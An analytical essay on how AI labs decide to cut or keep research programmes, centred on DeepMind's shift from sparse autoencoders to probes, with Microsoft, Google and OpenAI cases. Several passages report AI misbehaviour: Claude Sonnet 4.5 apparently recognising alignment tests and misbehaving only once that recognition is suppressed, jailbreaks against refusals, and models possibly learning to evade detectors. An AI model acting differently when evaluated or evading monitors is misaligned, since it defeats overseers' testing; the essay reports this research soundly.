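An exit grant is a final grant a funder makes after deciding to stop supporting an organisation. It gives the organisation time to look for other funders, or to finish its work and help its staff find jobs.

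Suppose the speculative programme in the opening example is an outside organisation that costs 10 a year and produces 6. An exit grant of half a year's funding costs 5 and produces 3. If the funder could have got 3.5 from the same money elsewhere, the grant reduces total output by 0.5. Now suppose the extra time raises the organisation's chance of finding a new funder from 40 to 60 percent, and the new funder would otherwise have got 3 a year from its money. The expected gain is 0.2 × (6 − 3), or 0.6 for each year that the new support lasts. One year of support is enough for the expected gain to slightly exceed the loss, and the total gain grows if the new funder stays longer.

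The grant has to last long enough for other funders to decide. If they take six months, three months of money won't help much. The funder also has to say clearly that the grant is the last one, or the organisation may treat it as a renewal and put off looking for money elsewhere.

The funder should tell other funders why it is leaving. Otherwise they may assume it has found something wrong, and a rescue will become less likely just when the organisation needs one. If the funder is leaving because its own priorities have changed, saying so does no harm. If it thinks the research no longer has a route to a useful result, it should say that too, and pay only for an orderly closure. Encouraging someone else to take over would just move the waste to another budget.

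A lab can do the same for its own teams by guaranteeing them a place in another programme and a few months of compute to finish their experiments. This makes closures more expensive but gives researchers less reason to hide that a project is failing.

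## What happened when labs cut or shrank programmes?

Labs rarely explain publicly why they cut a research programme. Google DeepMind was one of the few that did. Its interpretability team published its reasons and the experiments behind the decision.

### Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a large set of "features", using only a few at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept in the model, such as violence or profanity.

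Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the announcement, reasoned that if the method could ever reveal something as subtle as a hidden goal, it should already be able to do something useful. They tested whether it could recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The training set had 4,046 prompts. A separate set of 3,850 came from other sources and used jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. It also included harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as repeating a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

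The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds the results. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9 percent of the time. A detector that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite.

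Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. This probe ranked about one in 20 pairs of unfamiliar prompts in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe trained on the original activity, so the autoencoder was losing information about harmful intent.

This was a hard test for sparse autoencoders, because the linear probe's nearly perfect score left almost no room for improvement. The autoencoders also helped the team find a flaw in the data. One feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. If nobody had fixed that, the probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on new prompts. Extra training on chat data closed about half of the gap between the autoencoders and the probe, so the method was still improving.

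Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough to justify the change on their own. They also gave weight to other groups' disappointing attempts to use sparse autoencoders to detect concepts, remove knowledge from models and steer behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods performed similarly even on tasks where sparse autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. That paper wasn't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both studies.

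### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025 the team made a larger change, which it explained in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Instead, it would pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

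The team admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its earlier work. It had judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity from a few features, without knowing how much a better score mattered. A later experiment suggests that this measure was misleading and could make a programme look more successful to a research head than it was. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

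The team's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers identified a pattern of internal activity linked to that recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The pattern that worked best came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite all the research that had gone into them.

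Google DeepMind argued that the marginal interpretability researcher would probably do more good on proxy tasks, but not that everyone should stop ambitious work, which it called "one bet among several". This is plausible because the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda. If one team leaves, many others can still look for a complete understanding.

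A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that choosing work by its expected impact within ten years steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements. The first argument seems to apply better to a university than to this team, which thinks AGI could well arrive within two to five years and particularly values work that would be useful by then.

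### Why OpenAI and Anthropic researchers disagreed

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, made the opposing case the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Without knowing why the fix works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. Gao argued that a full explanation of a model's behaviour would be more likely to hold for future systems, or at least to give researchers warning before a safety method fails.

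Gao also thought the ambitious programme was making measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because OpenAI trained special models that were easier to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an ordinary one.

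Gao conceded that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Those measures are therefore useless for deciding how many people to assign to a programme, because it could improve a good deal before its score moved.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published a month after DeepMind's announcement on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and urged DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei expected AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" as early as 2026 or 2027 and thought it unacceptable to deploy them without understanding them.

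Some of Amodei's evidence was the kind that DeepMind's team had learned to distrust. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one model, but that count is little evidence of what anyone could do with them. Amodei also thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so Anthropic had found perhaps 3 percent of them. Better evidence came from an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. Some of the teams that succeeded made good use of interpretability tools.

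Anthropic also had a commercial reason to continue. Amodei hoped interpretability would give it an advantage in industries where customers need explanations for a model's decisions. If so, Anthropic would have paid for much of this research whatever DeepMind did, which made it safer for DeepMind to leave.

### Was it a good cut?

The probes that had beaten sparse autoencoders turned out to be useful in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best were about as accurate as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. Four of the eight people who signed the March 2025 announcement worked on the project, so at least some of the researchers moved to work that produced results.

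The probes had weaknesses that the original experiment hadn't revealed. Existing designs failed on long prompts, and the new ones did little to stop attackers who kept changing their approach.

The team also kept the work easy to restart. In December 2025 it publicly released a large new set of sparse autoencoders covering every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. Basic research on the method was still a low priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues say they built the set in response to a surge of work using sparse autoencoders to study models (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The March announcement had described what might bring the team back, such as significant progress on the method's core problems. Those conditions are looser than a stopping rule, but most labs don't publish even that much.

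Other people are continuing what DeepMind cut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, lists both ambitious and pragmatic interpretability among six current approaches to the field.

The main risk is that the probes will miss some failures that sparse autoencoders might catch. Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they can't build one for a danger nobody has thought of. *Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective with known ones. Another risk, raised by a commenter on Gao's post, is that developers who use a detector's output to correct a model may teach the model to evade the detector. Deeper understanding might be less vulnerable to this problem, but DeepMind can rely on other labs to look for it only as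 long as they publish what they find.

On balance I think the cut was right. But it's hard to say how much DeepMind gained without knowing how many people and chips it moved.

### Microsoft's AI Frontiers group

The first capabilities case is Microsoft's AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people inside Microsoft Research. The machine-learning researcher John Langford helped set it up in 2023 because he believed that one person with a clever idea could no longer move fast enough to show that it worked. The group built tools for AI agents, and several members in New York looked for new ways to train and design models. In early September 2026, Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division that builds the company's models.

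Langford (2026), in *The End of AI Frontiers*, acknowledged that the merger could make sense on the surface because it would concentrate effort and each side was ahead in some areas. Langford also knew of at least four separate efforts at Microsoft to build model-training software, a good argument for merging some of them.

But Langford described the core philosophy at Microsoft AI as "scaling, and aggressively not research", and wrote that its leaders didn't really want the group. Langford couldn't get new methods seriously considered there and left the company. According to Langford, the other founding leaders came to similar conclusions.

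Microsoft's account differs from Langford's. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) quotes Microsoft's statement, on a Microsoft Research web page, that the lab will continue its research on agents and models inside Microsoft AI. Microsoft updated that page on September 14, more than seven weeks before Langford's post, so it was not replying to him. Both accounts may be accurate, since a lab can keep its name, its director and its work on agents while losing the people who wanted to change how models are trained.

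One of the group's projects, a paper Langford co-wrote on a new design called the full-bandwidth transformer, gives a rough idea of what was at stake. According to EconoTimes, billion-parameter models using the design did as well, or nearly as well, as standard models trained on about 50 percent more text. They would therefore need about a third less training text. Suppose Microsoft AI spends $1 billion a year on training (an invented figure), the cost depends only on the amount of text, and there is a 10 percent chance that the reduction carries over to large models. The expected saving from this project alone is then about $33 million a year, or $670,000 for each of the group's 50 people.

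A billion parameters is small, though, and many methods that help small models stop helping at larger sizes. Scaling has far more predictable returns, as Langford admits. If Microsoft AI was short of people to prepare training data, moving some researchers to that work may have been worth more than another experiment.

The work also looks like a hedge. If scaling becomes too expensive, a design that needs less training will be worth much more, while extra data preparation for the existing design may not help enough. Microsoft can still use what the group has published, and everyone at Microsoft Research had access to the group's training code. ByteDance has run experiments on a related method, so outsiders might carry on part of the programme. But Microsoft can't easily recover the leadership. Langford decided against returning to Microsoft Research partly because the research there had no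 route to real use, and partly because doing good work no longer seemed to protect a team. If other researchers there draw the same conclusion, the company will have trouble persuading them to take risks.

It is too early to compare the group's work inside Microsoft AI with its earlier work. It is also unclear how many of its members still do the same kind of research. Knowing that would help more than either account in judging whether Microsoft cut the programme or only moved it.

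### Google DeepMind's reorganisation and AlphaFold

On August 5, 2026, Google announced an overhaul of DeepMind. Demis Hassabis stepped aside as its chief and became chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. The next day, staff learned that some teams were moving from DeepMind into the main company, according to two of the sources in The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting.

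People familiar with the changes told Reuters that they were meant to help Google catch up with rivals. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been urging staff for months to commit fully to Gemini, the company's main model. By August Google had delayed the next flagship version by two months because it lagged behind competitors in areas such as coding. The Business Times also reports concerns that DeepMind is losing its remaining autonomy, which Google has been reducing since it bought the lab in 2014. Less autonomy could affect speculative work if Google judges research mainly by what it adds to Gemini.

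Google hasn't made clear why Gemini was delayed, so it is hard to judge how much researchers transferred from elsewhere would have helped. Each transfer could have been very valuable if the team was short of experienced researchers, but if it was short of chips or good ideas, transfers would mostly have given it more people to supervise.

The day before the overhaul, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported that DeepMind had recently disbanded the dedicated AlphaFold team (覃, 2026, *谷歌诺奖团队解散，大厂AI研究体系为何集体进入大洗牌？*). Many of the researchers had moved to Gemini and AI coding, and some core members had left. The article gives no source for this, so it is weak evidence. 覃 adds that Google is still pursuing research in biology, mathematics, weather and robotics, increasingly on top of Gemini.

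If the report is right, the decision had some merit. Outsiders had come fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within months, so other groups could probably continue much of the work. The researchers may also have been more valuable to Google on Gemini. The loss would be in biology, and to weigh it against a better coding model, a research head has to decide how much each is worth. AlphaFold was never much of a hedge against Gemini's failure, because predicting protein structures wouldn't give Google another route to a general-purpose model. Rebuilding the team could be expensive, especially if the people who left were the ones who knew why earlier designs had failed.

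Chinese companies have made similar changes. 覃 reports that Tencent closed its AI Lab in March 2026 and moved the staff to its language-model department and a centre for collaboration with universities. At Alibaba, a language-model team called AliceMind lost an internal contest around 2022 and merged with the winning project, M6. The combined group became the core of the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's main family of models. AliceMind's staff kept working on the same problem, so Alibaba retained much of what they knew. But several senior researchers left Alibaba's research academy at about the same time, and Qwen's success doesn't show what they would have built if they had stayed.

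### Two teams at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). It is unclear whether the work ended or moved to other teams.

If the same people now run the same tests in other teams, OpenAI may have lost little, and the testers may hear about new models sooner. But they could also end up reporting to managers who want those models released. If the tests stopped, outsiders could replace only some of them, because the rest would require access to unreleased models. A company can cut the tenth person from a testing team without much harm, but the first few provide its basic protection against a dangerous release. To find out whether the tests moved or stopped, one would have to know who now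 runs them, how much time those people have and whether they can still delay a launch.

OpenAI also reportedly dissolved its robotics team in November 2026. The cut would be reasonable if the team had been waiting for better general models, but a serious loss if it had collected data and equipment that would take years to replace. Judging it would require knowing how much the team was spending and where its members went.

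### A speculative bet that OpenAI kept

OpenAI's early work on reasoning models is the best-known recent example of a lab keeping an unpopular programme. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, recorded in late 2025, Chen said the lab had bet on these models more than two years earlier.

A research head who ranked programmes by recent results would probably have cut this programme. Any additional chips it received could have gone to pretraining, which was already showing returns. The argument for keeping it was that it might still work if larger pretraining runs became disappointing, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2024. It would not have helped if language models had failed altogether, because a reasoning model starts from a pretrained one.

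Other labs released their own reasoning models within months of o1, but they had o1 to learn from. If every lab, including OpenAI, had waited for another to go first, reasoning models would have arrived later. Chen also argues that whoever finds a new method first understands the related ideas better and gets to shape how the method develops.

Accounts of the bet's success tend to leave out its downsides. Chen said in the same interview that OpenAI had spent the previous half-year "supercharging" its pretraining and building a strong team around it. If the company had neglected pretraining while it concentrated on reasoning, this rebuilding was a consequence of the bet, but it may instead have been a response to technical problems that would have come up anyway. Judging whether the original decision was good, and not just lucky, would require knowing how much compute reasoning used before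 its first convincing result and how many other unpopular bets OpenAI was funding at the time.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Suppose a lab has 20 speculative projects, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, and it has to cut half of them. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one of the ten surviving projects succeeds, and the same chance that at least one of the ten cut projects would have succeeded. The head of research can describe a surviving project's success in interviews, but nobody finds out whether a cut project would have succeeded.

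The people who describe cuts aren't a random sample either. DeepMind's interpretability team chose to change direction and its members kept their jobs, so they could discuss their mistakes fairly comfortably. Langford disagreed with Microsoft's decision and had already left. Researchers who stay on after a cut they dislike have good reason to keep quiet, and so do managers who closed something valuable. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote "Most people pivot quietly" when thanking Nanda for writing about the decision.

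We learn how an abandoned programme would have turned out mainly when someone else continues it. For example, ByteDance or another company could show whether designs like the full-bandwidth transformer work in large models. The comparison is still imperfect, because the company that continues the work may have better people or more chips than the one that stopped.

Interpretability is the clearest case for such a comparison, because Amodei set a public goal for 2027. If Anthropic meets it with methods that DeepMind dropped, DeepMind probably gave up too early. If Anthropic meets it with simple probes and steering, that would support DeepMind's decision. If Anthropic misses it, the result would be harder to interpret, because the ambitious programme might still have needed a few more years. Amodei himself forecast that a reliable "MRI for AI" would take five to ten years.
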